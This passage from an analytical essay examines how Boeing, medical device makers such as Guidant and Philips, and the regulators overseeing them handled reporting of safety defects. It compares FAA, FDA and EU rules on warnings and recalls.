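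A maintenance manual explains how to do a job, while the planning document lists which jobs an airline should do and how often. Boeing put the new check only in the manual. UPS took this to mean that its existing inspections were enough, so its mechanics had instructions for a check that was not on their schedule. Mechanics told investigators that they did not know about the 2011 letter.

ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which carried out the 2021 inspections for UPS, gave a similar account. Its vice president, Chris Hentz, wrote that UPS had required mechanics to look for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026). He and UPS also complained that Boeing's guidance was inconsistent, because a single Boeing letter had described the existing inspection requirements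 as sufficient and also advised that changes to the bearing inspection "were warranted".

Boeing replied in its own filing that it had based its judgment about the bearing on the information available at the time, and that it had recommended better inspections in its letter. It also said that operators are responsible for their own maintenance, in coordination with regulators, and that its manuals and planning documents contain only recommendations.

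Boeing has a point about the recommendation, because the two statements in the letter are compatible if they mean that airlines should inspect at the same intervals but also look at the race. UPS could have added that step without taking aircraft out of service more often, and its own fleet had already had a bearing problem. But Boeing weakened its advice by telling operators that the fault was not a safety matter, and it could have removed the ambiguity by adding the check to the planning document.

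UPS also argued that the check might not have saved Flight 2976. Its records for the aircraft contained no sign that the race had moved, and hearing testimony indicated that a race can break without moving visibly. UPS has an interest in this argument but may be right about this aircraft. But after the crash, inspectors found displaced races on three of its 26 MD-11s. Regular checks might have exposed some of these earlier and given UPS reason to doubt Boeing's letter.

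### How the judgment affected a later decision

A more thorough inspection might also have caught the damage. The FAA required airlines to examine the lugs with advanced testing equipment, starting when an aircraft had made 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing applied to postpone the first such inspection on 104 parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. The first inspection of the lugs would move to 29,260 flights, and later inspections would be further apart. According to Insurance Journal, the change would let airlines combine large maintenance jobs and keep aircraft in service longer.

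Boeing supported the application with a calculation of how long the lugs should last before fatigue became a problem. By then, mechanics had already found a cracked lug at less than a quarter of the proposed limit, and seven of the ten bearing failures had been discovered. The FAA approved the change. Flight 2976's aircraft had made 21,043 flights when it crashed, so under the original limit it should already have had the inspection.

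Aviation Week explains that the FAA relies heavily on the maker's analysis, including its formal safety reports, in these decisions. Boeing had opened only one formal case on the bearing, which covered two of the ten failures, and had labelled it not a safety issue. An FAA engineer who searched those reports in 2014 would have found little reason to refuse.

The large number of reports made a pattern harder to spot. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. The agency classes about half as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Airlines report defects separately, but they use inconsistent part names and codes, which witnesses said made it harder to search for trends. Under the current process, Boeing would open a separate case for each similar failure, which could prompt the FAA to investigate.

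### What Boeing and the FAA conceded

Officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged at the hearing that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead to the lugs breaking. Scott Hirsch, Boeing's senior director of fleet operations, testified that the early failures would be reportable under today's process. He could not explain why Boeing had reported only some of them, because the company no longer has complete records of the seven it knew about. The missing records include its analysis of the 2002 failure.

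According to Clifford Law Offices' *NTSB Reviews Panel Design Requirement in UPS Crash Hearings* (2026), Boeing staff also accepted that the bearing should have been classed as a part whose failure could be catastrophic. During the MD-11's development, the pylon's manufacturer, Rohr, had put the lugs in that class but not the bearing. This looks mistaken in hindsight, since a broken bearing could damage the lugs.

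Shannon Deckard, UPS's director of quality assurance, testified that knowing about the lug damage would have increased the airline's concern: "Had we known more, we could have done more with this." Deckard's claim is plausible because UPS had twice reviewed letters that did not mention this damage, although witnesses tend to be confident, after a disaster, about what they would have done to prevent it. UPS also said Boeing had sent it nothing more about bearing failures after 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

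Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, thought Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance firm had all played some part. NTSB member John DeLeeuw told the hearing, "We had something here, we just didn't do anything about it," quoted in Air Data News' *NTSB questions why earlier MD-11 pylon failures did not prevent fatal UPS*.

The official cause of the Flight 2976 crash has not been determined. The NTSB's news items up to 27 October 2026 did not include a final report, and in July the press expected one in late 2026 or early 2027. The FAA grounded the MD-11 after the crash and allowed it to fly again in May 2026. Operators must now replace the bearing every 4,000 flights. UPS has retired its MD-11s, while FedEx has resumed flying its own.

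### Silence and false reassurance

Boeing's judgment about the alert looks more defensible than its judgment about the bearing. The first may have been correct, and the FAA endorsed it even after a crash. Boeing later admitted that the second was wrong. Customers could not test either judgment, because they did not know about the alert finding and had Boeing's conclusion about the bearing without the evidence that contradicted it.

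The MD-11 letters were better than nothing, because they showed airlines where to look. But by saying that the findings did not affect safety, Boeing also gave UPS a reason not to check. If Boeing had described the broken races and damaged lugs without giving an opinion on safety, UPS's engineers would have had to form their own. They might have reached the same conclusion as Boeing, but they would have known that a lug had cracked after 6,058 flights.

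Makers can reasonably object to sending only raw findings. Airlines receive many notices and usually know less about the design than the maker does, so the maker's opinion helps them decide what to do first. This is a reason to send the opinion along with the facts behind it. Boeing could have reported the damage to the lugs in one more sentence of the 2011 letter, without sending another notice.

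Makers also need customers to report failures. In December 2022 a bearing failed on a FedEx aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA received a report. No one has established why, but operators who had read Boeing's assurance that such a failure was not a safety matter had less reason to report one. Boeing may therefore have received less of the evidence that could have shown its assurance was wrong.

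## Medical device makers: recalls begun by the firm and classified by the regulator

When a medical device maker recalls a product in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rates the danger for itself and publishes the result. This gives hospitals a second assessment besides the maker's, which airlines did not have when Boeing told them how serious it thought the bearing fault was. But the maker normally decides whether to start a recall, and it can wait up to ten working days after starting one before telling the FDA.

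Suppose a ventilator maker used relays from the faulty batch in 2,000 machines, which it sold to fifty hospitals. Some hospitals have lent machines to patients at home. The relay connects a backup battery if the mains power fails. On 2 February 2026, one of the maker's engineers tests a ventilator that a hospital returned for an unrelated repair. The relay's contacts stick and the machine stops. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened to a patient.

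### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

The maker may first have to send the FDA an adverse event report under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, it has 30 calendar days to report information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the maker could have to report the failure on the test bench. If the engineer had only noticed the wrong coating on an invoice, the maker would have no malfunction to report.

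The 30 days start when the maker becomes aware of the event. Under US federal regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*), the maker is aware as soon as any of its employees is. The ventilator report is therefore due by 4 March even if the engineer tells nobody about the failure. The reporting periods for the nuclear industry and American aviation both start later.

A maker must report to the FDA within five working days of learning that a reportable event calls for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*. The FDA can also make a written demand for five-day reports, and the maker must then send one for every similar event during the period the agency sets.

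The maker must investigate each event and its cause. It is responsible for anything it could learn by testing the device or contacting the hospital, and it must explain any gaps in its report.

A device maker need not report an event if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to rule the device out as a cause. The same exception covers a malfunction that such a person would think unlikely to cause serious harm if it happened again. The Code of Federal Regulations counts doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified. A biomedical engineer on the maker's staff might close a case about a ventilator, for example, on the grounds that hospitals have generators. The maker would have to keep the information behind that decision on file.

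Under the Code of Federal Regulations, hospitals must report a death linked to a device within ten working days, to both the FDA and the maker. They normally report serious injuries only to the maker. They do not have to report malfunctions, so a hospital whose ventilator stops during a routine power test can repair it without reporting the fault.

### The decision to correct or remove a product

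The maker must next decide what to do about the other 1,999 ventilators. Its staff judge the danger to patients in what firms usually call a "health hazard evaluation". In the FDA's recall policy (21 CFR Part 7), that term means an assessment by a committee of FDA scientists, while the maker supplies its own "evaluation of the risk".

The FDA's committee considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, which patients face the greatest danger, how serious and how likely the harm is, and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be. A maker has good reason to consider the same factors. For example, a nurse in intensive care would probably notice a stopped ventilator within seconds, but a patient asleep at home might have nobody nearby and no generator. An evaluation based only on hospital use could therefore badly understate the risk.

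A maker that decides to act can make a *correction*, such as a repair, a new label or an inspection, which leaves the device where it is, or a *removal*, which takes it somewhere else. Either one is a recall if the FDA considers the product to be breaking the law and would take legal action over it. A hospital may therefore go on using a recalled ventilator after a technician has replaced a faulty relay.

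Neither Part 7 nor Part 806, the rule on reporting corrections and removals, sets a deadline for deciding whether to act. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires a maker to report a correction or removal within ten working days of starting it, if it is meant to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. If the ventilator maker began replacing relays on 4 May, its report would be due by 18 May. If it waited for heat tests to end in October before deciding, the report would be due correspondingly later. The FDA should have had the Part 803 report since March, but that rule does not require the maker to tell the hospitals.

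The FDA's 1997 rule, *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals*, set the threshold for these reports at a "risk to health". This corresponds to the two more serious of the FDA's three classes of recall, so a maker can fix a trivial fault without reporting it.

A Part 806 report must include the name and address of every customer that received the device and copies of all letters about the correction. FDA staff can then call the customers and read what the maker told them. The maker may deny that its report is an admission that the device hurt anyone, which may ease its fear of lawsuits.

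A maker that corrects or removes a device without reporting it to the FDA must keep a record that describes the events and the action taken, includes copies of all communications, and justifies the decision not to report. A designated person must review that justification. The maker must keep the record for two years beyond the expected life of the device, even if it stops making the product, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it.

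Unlike the nuclear rule, Part 806 requires a record only if the maker corrects or removes something. If the ventilator maker decides to leave all the relays in place, it has no correction to record. It may still have a Part 803 file on the failed test, but that file concerns whether to report the event, not whether to warn hospitals.

### Letters, classes and checks

The maker writes to its customers and draws up a recall plan. The plan covers how far down the distribution chain the recall will go, whether the public needs a warning, and how many customers the maker will contact to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The maker can check all customers, a sample as small as 2 percent, or none. It does not have to wait for the FDA to review the plan before starting the recall.

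Under Part 7, the letter should identify the affected products, explain the hazard briefly, give specific instructions and provide an easy way to reply. It should leave out promotional material and "irrelevant qualifications". For the more serious recalls, the maker should mark both the letter and the envelope "urgent". The maker is responsible for promptly notifying its *direct accounts*, the customers it supplies itself, and they should pass the notice on where necessary. A hospital that bought its ventilators through a distributor therefore also depends on the distributor for the notice.

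These recall provisions are guidance for an action the FDA treats as voluntary. The FDA can go to court if a firm refuses a request to recall a product or carries out a recall badly. But as in the nuclear and aviation rules, the maker's firmest reporting duty is to the regulator.

Once the FDA has the maker's information, it assigns the recall to one of three classes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 3,934 recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. The examples and totals below come from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025):

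| Class | Danger to patients | Example | Number of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 (9%) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags | 3,468 (88%) |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Breathing circuits labelled with the wrong expiry date | 116 (3%) |

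The FDA's classification gives hospitals an assessment of the danger that is independent of the maker, but the agency took an average of 32 working days, more than six weeks, to classify Class I recalls begun in 2024. Until then, hospitals may have only the maker's letter to go by. Trade associations and a group representing doctors also complained to GAO that the FDA does not publish the reasons for its classifications. FDA officials replied that makers can ask for the reasons.

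The FDA can recommend changes to the maker's recall plan but cannot require them. In one case officials described to GAO, the agency wanted a press announcement and the maker did not. The FDA can then issue its own warning, but some of the people GAO interviewed thought conflicting messages could confuse patients and doctors. In other cases, makers wanted to write only to doctors, while the FDA wanted them to notify patients too. Officials also persuaded one maker, which had planned only to change a device's instructions, to remove the device.

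### When the FDA takes over the decision

When the FDA wants a recall, it usually persuades the maker to begin one. In 145 of the 3,934 recalls, the FDA identified the violation and the maker then acted voluntarily. The FDA ordered no recalls and formally requested only one, of diagnostic devices it had not approved for sale.

Under section 518(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a notice about a device that presents "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* allows this only if the notice is necessary to remove the risk and no other provision of the Act offers a more practicable way to do so. The notice must go to the doctors and others who prescribe or use the device, and normally to the patients at risk. If the FDA finds that telling patients directly would endanger them more than not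 telling them, their doctors must arrange to inform them. The FDA must consult those who will send the notice before issuing the order.

There seems to be no public count of these orders. Boyle (2022), in *FDA slams Philips for slow CPAP recall, further boosting competitors' positions*, called the order issued that March to Philips, which makes breathing machines, "rare". If a notice would not be enough, section 518(b) allows the FDA to order a repair, replacement or refund. The agency must first offer a hearing and find, among other things, reasonable grounds to believe that the maker did not properly design or manufacture the device.

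Section 518(e), which Congress added in 1990, deals with the most dangerous products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 810* sets out the procedure:

1. The FDA offers the firm a chance to consult. It must then find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm or death.
2. It orders the firm to stop distributing the device at once and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it.
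3. The firm can ask for a hearing, ordinarily held within ten working days of the order, or for a written review.
4. The FDA decides within 15 working days of the hearing whether to cancel the order, change it or extend it to a recall.
5. If it orders a recall, the firm must follow a plan that the FDA has reviewed and, if necessary, changed.

The FDA cannot order a recall from individual patients, but it must make sure they are notified. It also will not order the firm to remove devices from a hospital if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in use, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available. Removing 2,000 ventilators before replacements arrived could kill more people than the relays would.

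The FDA has used this power four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and has not used it since 1992. GAO found that makers almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one, which suggests that the threat of an order works. But officials also told GAO that the procedure takes too much time and staff to be practical for settling disagreements over a recall plan. Makers presumably know this, so the threat may do little to stop a firm that is willing to recall a product but wants to send customers a mildly worded letter.

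The legal test is also demanding, because Part 810 defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. It does not specify whether that applies to a single device or to all those in use. If one ventilator relay in a thousand sticks, the maker could argue that no particular ventilator is likely to kill anyone. The FDA could reply that a death is likely across 2,000 machines.

### The European rule

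In the European Union, Articles 87 to 89 of the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, govern these reports and notices. Makers report to a national regulator, which the regulation calls a competent authority. A *serious incident* includes a malfunction that might have led to death or serious harm, so a European maker could also have to report the ventilator that failed on the test bench. The deadlines depend on severity:

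| What the maker must report | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the event requires action to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| A death | 30 days | 10 days |
| An unexpected serious decline in someone's health | 30 days | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 30 days | 15 days |
| A correction or removal to reduce a health risk | Within 10 working days after starting | Before starting, except in an emergency |

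The periods in the European column are upper limits, because makers must report sooner if they establish or suspect a link to the device. A maker that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it on time. Article 88 requires makers to report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Boeing had no comparable duty to look for a trend in its bearing reports.

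When a European maker decides on a *field safety corrective action*, such as replacing the relays, Article 89 requires it to tell users without delay in a *field safety notice*. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first send the authority a draft for comment. The notice must explain the malfunction and the risks "without understating the level of risk" and clearly state what users should do. Boeing's letters about the MD-11 bearing did not mention the damaged lugs, so they would have been hard to defend under this standard.

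The authority assesses the risk and whether the maker's action is adequate. Under Article 89, it can comment on the draft customer notice but cannot veto it, though other parts of the European regulation let authorities order makers to correct or withdraw dangerous devices. The regulation requires makers to notify customers, but only once they decide to act, and Articles 87 to 89 set no deadline for that decision.

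### Late reports and slow oversight

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether American makers meet their reporting deadlines. It examined makers' reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. According to *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late or with missing, invalid dates* (Becker's Hospital Review), the study covered more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. These described 13,587 deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions.

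Makers filed about 600,000 of the adverse event reports late, or 13.6 percent. More than two-thirds of the late reports were sent over six months after the maker learned of the event. The often-quoted figure of nearly one-third also includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Three makers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025). The FDA could therefore reduce late reporting considerably by dealing with a few firms.

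The study could measure only reports that makers eventually sent. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets had overheated and burned patients. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent it a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. In an editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers argued that regulators should also search data from routine medical care for signs of harm. Such a search could reveal injuries that a maker had failed to report, though probably not a faulty relay that had not yet injured anyone.

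GAO found that makers had identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of recalls, which shows how heavily the system relies on them to come forward. The figure excludes faults that makers decided to leave alone, so it doesn't measure what share of all defects they find and disclose. The FDA receives between 2 million and 4 million adverse event reports a year, and its staff are unlikely to spot every pattern that a maker has missed or ignored.

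Makers can also start a recall but do too little. In 2022 the FDA warned doctors that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers a safety notice that gave new advice on handling a blockage but left the tubes in use. The FDA put the recall in Class I that September. The company did not tell customers to stop using the tubes and remove them until July 2024, by which time it had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death.

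FDA staff are supposed to catch recalls that are not working. They told GAO that they have too few people, so they often don't review makers' progress reports or check in person whether customers received and followed the recall notice. They concentrate on Class I recalls and the early stages of the process. The agency tried to hire three more recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 prevented it.

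The shortage also delays the end of a recall. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the maker finishing its work, but it missed that target in 74 percent of the closed cases GAO analysed. The true share was probably higher, because GAO counted three months as 90 working days, which is longer than three calendar months. Class I recalls stayed open for an average of 263 working days after the maker finished. Until the FDA closes the recall, a repaired device still appears under an open recall, and a trade association warned that this might lead patients to choose a less effective treatment.

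GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, plan for the staff the agency needs. It also recommended assessing whether the FDA should have the power to impose changes on a maker's recall plan. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

The FDA has done more to speed up its public warnings. In November 2024 it began a pilot programme of *early alerts*, which warn of potentially serious recalls in selected fields, including heart devices, before the agency has classified them. In one case GAO described, the public learned of a problem three working days after the maker began its recall. The FDA announced an expansion of the programme in September 2025, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff. GAO gave examples of alerts but no evidence on whether hospitals stopped using dangerous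 devices sooner.

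## Guidant and Philips: patients and doctors told late

In 2002 Guidant, an American maker of heart devices, discovered that one of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit. It changed the design that year but kept selling units with the old design. It told doctors about the fault only in May 2005, after a student died and as a newspaper was about to publish the story. Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in June 2021 because of crumbling foam, more than five years after a customer complained about it. Nine months later the FDA found that many patients still had not heard of the recall.

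### A defibrillator that could short-circuit

An *implantable defibrillator* sits under the skin of the chest and monitors the heartbeat. If the rhythm becomes dangerously fast or chaotic, the device charges and delivers a shock. In Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, the insulation on a wire could deteriorate, letting current jump across the inside of the device (*arcing*) instead of reaching the heart. This happened while the device was charging, so it could fail without warning when the patient needed it.

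Guidant later admitted in court that it had discovered the problem in 2002 and had changed the device that April and again on 13 November, when it added an insulating sleeve. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota sets out these admissions. The second change seems to have worked, since nobody has reported arcing in a Prizm made after it.

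The fullest account of what happened inside Guidant comes from twelve outside experts whom the company appointed in 2005 and allowed to see its documents and interview its staff. Their *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) describes how an engineer opened a file on the arcing failures in May 2002 and the company closed it in April 2003. Old units kept failing, but the engineer monitoring them chose not to reopen the file because Guidant had already fixed the design. Thousands of patients still had the earlier version. By the time the company reopened the file in November 2004, it knew of 21 failures.

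The committees that reviewed the file did not have to tell senior managers about it, and no doctor at the company had patient safety as a main responsibility. The chief medical officer of the heart-rhythm division heard about the failures from a sales representative at a conference in March 2004.

Guidant also left its old stock on the market. Surgeons implanted about 4,000 more unfixed units in roughly the year after the correction. About 1,300 of these came from Guidant's own warehouse, and the rest were already with its sales staff or in hospitals. The company defended this in a statement quoted in the blog post *Guidant's Short Circuit, Reloaded* (2005), saying its data showed the original version to be "a highly reliable life-saving device".

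### The death of Joshua Oukrop

On 14 March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart disease, collapsed and died on a bicycle trip in Utah, according to HealthDay's *Guidant under fire for "foot-dragging" over recalled implantable defibs* (2005). His Guidant Prizm defibrillator had short-circuited. His doctors then learned from Guidant that other Prizms had failed the same way, and urged the company to tell other doctors. Meier (2005) reported in *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* that Guidant declined because it did not consider the problem significant.

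Oukrop received his device in 2001, before Guidant knew of the fault, so withdrawing the old stock would not have helped him. A notice to doctors in 2002 or 2003 might have helped, because his illness put him at risk of sudden cardiac arrest and his doctors could have discussed a replacement with him.

On 18 May Richard Fogoros, a doctor who advised Guidant, told the company in a memo that it had violated a "sacred obligation" by substituting its own medical judgment for that of patients' doctors. He accepted that it had meant to act in patients' interests, according to Medical Device Daily. Guidant's letter to doctors was dated 23 May, as the *New York Times* prepared to publish. On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, the company recalled the Prizm and two related models, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2. The FDA (2005) announced on 1 July that it had put the recall in Class I, its most serious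 category.

The FDA knew of some failures before doctors did. Guidant had reported individual malfunctions to the agency, and in February 2005 it sent an annual report showing that some devices were short-circuiting. Meier (2005), in *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices*, found that the agency treats such reports as confidential and did not make the data public. It isn't clear when FDA staff read the report or what they concluded from it.

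### The risk of keeping the device and the risk of replacing it

Guidant's main defence was that a warning could do more harm than the fault. By December 2005 the company had confirmed 32 failures among about 26,000 Prizms made before the first correction, or 0.12 percent, and two of the patients affected had died. It projected a failure rate of 0.10 to 0.24 percent for the old units still in use. Doctors could not repair the wire without removing the device, and replacement surgery can cause a fatal infection. Guidant expected that frightened patients and cautious doctors would choose surgery anyway.

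Two Canadian heart specialists, Gould and Krahn, soon measured how dangerous that surgery was. For *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006), they surveyed 17 hospitals about defibrillators covered by warnings that several makers issued between October 2004 and October 2005. Of 2,915 patients with these devices, 533 had them replaced, and doctors followed those patients for an average of 2.7 months after the operation. Of the 533, 43 (8.1 percent) had complications, 31 (5.8 percent) needed another operation because of them, and two died after surgeons removed devices from infected sites. Across all 2,915 patients, the hospitals reported three malfunctions of the kind the makers had warned about, none of which hurt anyone.

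Applied to 10,000 people with an old Prizm, these figures give the following comparison:

| Outcome per 10,000 patients | Everyone keeps the device | Everyone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuits | 10 to 24 | None, if the new device lacks the fault |
| Further operations for major complications | None from replacement | About 580 |
| Deaths | At most 10 to 24 | About 38 |

In the first column, every short circuit is counted as a death, but only two of the 32 known failures were associated with one. At that rate, 10 to 24 failures would mean one or two deaths. The true figure is probably higher, because doctors often don't suspect a defibrillator when a heart patient dies, and the device may be buried with the patient. Even so, replacing every device appears more dangerous than leaving them all in place.

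The figure of 38 is very uncertain because it rests on two deaths among 533 patients. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 135 per 10,000. The study may also have overstated the danger. Krahn told Elrod (2006), in *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*, that he and his colleagues began it after seeing three serious infections within a month, one of them fatal. If the survey included that unusual cluster, the cluster raised its results. But the survey would also have missed infections that appeared after its short follow-up ended.

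The risk of replacement also depends on the hospital. FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006) reports that researchers at one centre found major complications in only 1.24 percent of replacements, including pacemakers. If deaths were rarer in the same proportion, replacing 10,000 devices there would kill about eight people, and replacement could be safer than keeping the device for a patient in particular danger.

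Guidant's failure rate was uncertain as well. When its engineers tested 3,279 old Prizms that hospitals had returned, they provoked a short circuit in 19, or 0.58 percent. The returned devices were not a random sample, so this doesn't give the rate for devices still in patients. But it is more than twice the highest rate the company had projected, and the company expected failures to become more common as the devices aged.

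For most patients, Guidant was probably right to advise against routine replacement. But the right choice for each patient also depended on individual risks that an average for 10,000 people doesn't reflect. Device failure was a greater danger to a patient whose heart had already needed several shocks, and surgery was riskier for someone prone to infection.

None of this justified selling the old stock. The 4,000 unfixed units that surgeons had not yet implanted could be exchanged without surgery, so the dangers of replacement did not apply to them. By Guidant's own projection, between 4 and 10 of them would eventually short-circuit. The company could have avoided these failures by shipping only the corrected version and collecting the old units.

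### Informing doctors and advising replacement

Guidant could have told doctors about the fault and advised them to leave the devices in place, as it eventually did in May 2005. The FDA took no position on replacement and urged patients to talk to their doctors.

Guidant's policy was that its heart-rhythm division would notify doctors when a device did not perform as well as predicted, or when it could recommend a way to improve patients' outcomes. Myerburg and colleagues understood this to mean that a fault had to be more frequent than expected and that the company also had to have a remedy to offer. Even a deadly fault would meet neither condition if it was rare and only surgery could correct it. Guidant had in effect decided that doctors needed to know about a fault only if the company wanted them to act on it.

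Doctors could also have used the information to choose another model for new patients, check devices more often, or examine a defibrillator more closely after an unexplained death. Those examinations would also have given Guidant better data on how often the Prizm failed. Myerburg and colleagues thought it was as wrong for a company to withhold information doctors need as to take the medical decision away from them.

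A serious objection to telling doctors remains, because many patients had their devices removed once they knew. About 17,000 old Prizms were still in patients in June 2005 and about 11,000 in December. Some of the patients had died or needed a new battery, but the warning probably accounts for much of the fall. If all 3,279 returned devices had come from replacement operations, and patients had died at the Canadian rate, surgery would have killed about 12 people, six times the number of deaths Guidant had linked to the fault in the Prizm. After Medtronic, a competitor, warned doctors in February 2005 about a battery that drained too fast, about 15 percent of the 87,000 patients with the device had it replaced.

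The objection is weaker against an early, detailed notice. In 2005, patients learned from the press both that the device had a fault and that the company had known for three years, so they had little reason to trust its advice to leave the device in place. A letter in 2002 with the number of failures, the risks of surgery and a recommendation against routine replacement might have led to fewer operations. Myerburg and colleagues acknowledged that doctors have no special training in weighing very small risks. They wanted companies to provide tools to help, because advice to "consult your doctor" is of little use if the doctor has no figures.

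They also rejected a fixed number of failures as the trigger for a warning. In their view, a company should refer even a single failure to its internal review body and to outside experts if the failure carried a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to recur in other patients. The Prizm would have met that test by 2002.

### The Renewal and the criminal case

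Guidant handled the Renewal, which had a similar fault, more cautiously but still did not tell doctors. In July 2004 a patient in Spain died when a Renewal failed to deliver a shock. Guidant attributed the short circuit to a random manufacturing error in its analysis, but later said in court that this was the first death it knew of from the flaw. It stopped shipping the model on 26 August 2004. In September, one of its committees recommended that hospitals continue to implant units they already had. At that time, 283 devices were in the field and another 85 were on consignment. The same committee had proposed that sales staff blame the shortage caused by the halt in shipments on "a manufacturing process/yield issue".

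In January 2005 the committee considered withdrawing the Renewal from the market. One alternative it noted was to wait for firmer statistics, by which time "most or all pre-fix devices will have been implanted". A recall of unused stock would then be pointless. When a fault is rare, a supplier that waits for statistical certainty may not act until all the faulty products have reached patients.

That March Guidant sent doctors a "product update" explaining what to do if a certain yellow warning appeared when they tested a Renewal. The doctor in Spain had seen this warning, found nothing wrong with the wires leading to the heart, and sent the patient home. The patient died about a week later. By the time of the update Guidant knew of twelve short circuits, but it did not mention them or the death. It told doctors what to do without telling them why, much as Boeing advised airlines on the MD-11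 bearing without telling them about the damaged lugs.

On 5 April 2010 Guidant, by then owned by Boston Scientific, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours:

- **A false report to the FDA.** In its annual report of August 2003, Guidant had told the agency that the November 2002 change to the Prizm did not affect the device's performance. It admitted that the change affected safety and effectiveness.
- **Failure to report a correction.** Guidant had not sent the FDA the Renewal update of March 2005 within ten working days, although the update was meant to reduce a risk to health.

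The first charge was for a false report, and the second was for sending doctors a message without also reporting it to the FDA. Neither was for failing to warn doctors or for selling the old Prizms. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found that nobody qualified as a victim of these crimes, because nothing suggested that the false report or the failure to report the message had itself injured a patient. He acknowledged in his order that this would frustrate the public.

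Frank rejected the first plea agreement, partly because it did not put Guidant on probation. On 12 January 2011 he sentenced the company to a fine of $253,962,251, a forfeiture of $42,079,675 and three years' probation (U.S. Department of Justice, *US v. Guidant LLC*, 2011). The fine and forfeiture totalled just over $296 million. Prosecutors also alleged that Guidant had advised its sales staff to tell doctors "nothing was broken" with the Renewal (U.S. Department of Justice, *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*).

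Guidant's customers had reacted much sooner. Its American sales of heart-rhythm devices fell from $469 million in the third quarter of 2004 to $331 million in the same quarter of 2005. The recalls caused some of that fall, but the company believed the affair had done the most damage to its standing with the doctors who chose its devices.

### Philips and the foam in its breathing machines

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Many of these machines contained polyurethane foam to muffle the motor. The foam could break down in heat and humidity, and users might then inhale particles or chemicals from it.

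FDA inspectors who visited Philips's plant in Pennsylvania in late 2021 found that the company had known of a customer's complaint about degrading foam by October 2015. They listed 14 tests and assessments of the foam or the chemicals it gave off, dating from April 2016 to January 2021. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* later traced complaints back to 2010, and reported that Philips had not passed on more than 3,700 of them to the FDA. Philips said that it had evaluated the early complaints case by case and had recognised their possible significance only in 2021.

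Philips told investors about the foam before it told patients. On 26 April 2021 it announced in its quarterly results that the foam might pose a risk and that it had set aside €250 million. It began the recall seven weeks later, on 14 June. The recall eventually covered about 5.5 million machines.

Philips advised people with sleep apnoea to stop using the machines and consult their doctors. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop without medical advice. But stopping treatment for apnoea can also be dangerous, and many patients waited months for a repaired or replacement machine.

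On 10 March 2022 the FDA issued Philips the rare notification order mentioned earlier, having concluded that the foam presented an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and that the company's notices had been inadequate. Patients and equipment suppliers had told the agency that they were unaware of the recall or did not know how to get a replacement. Philips had 45 days to notify everyone concerned, including the doctors who prescribed the machines.

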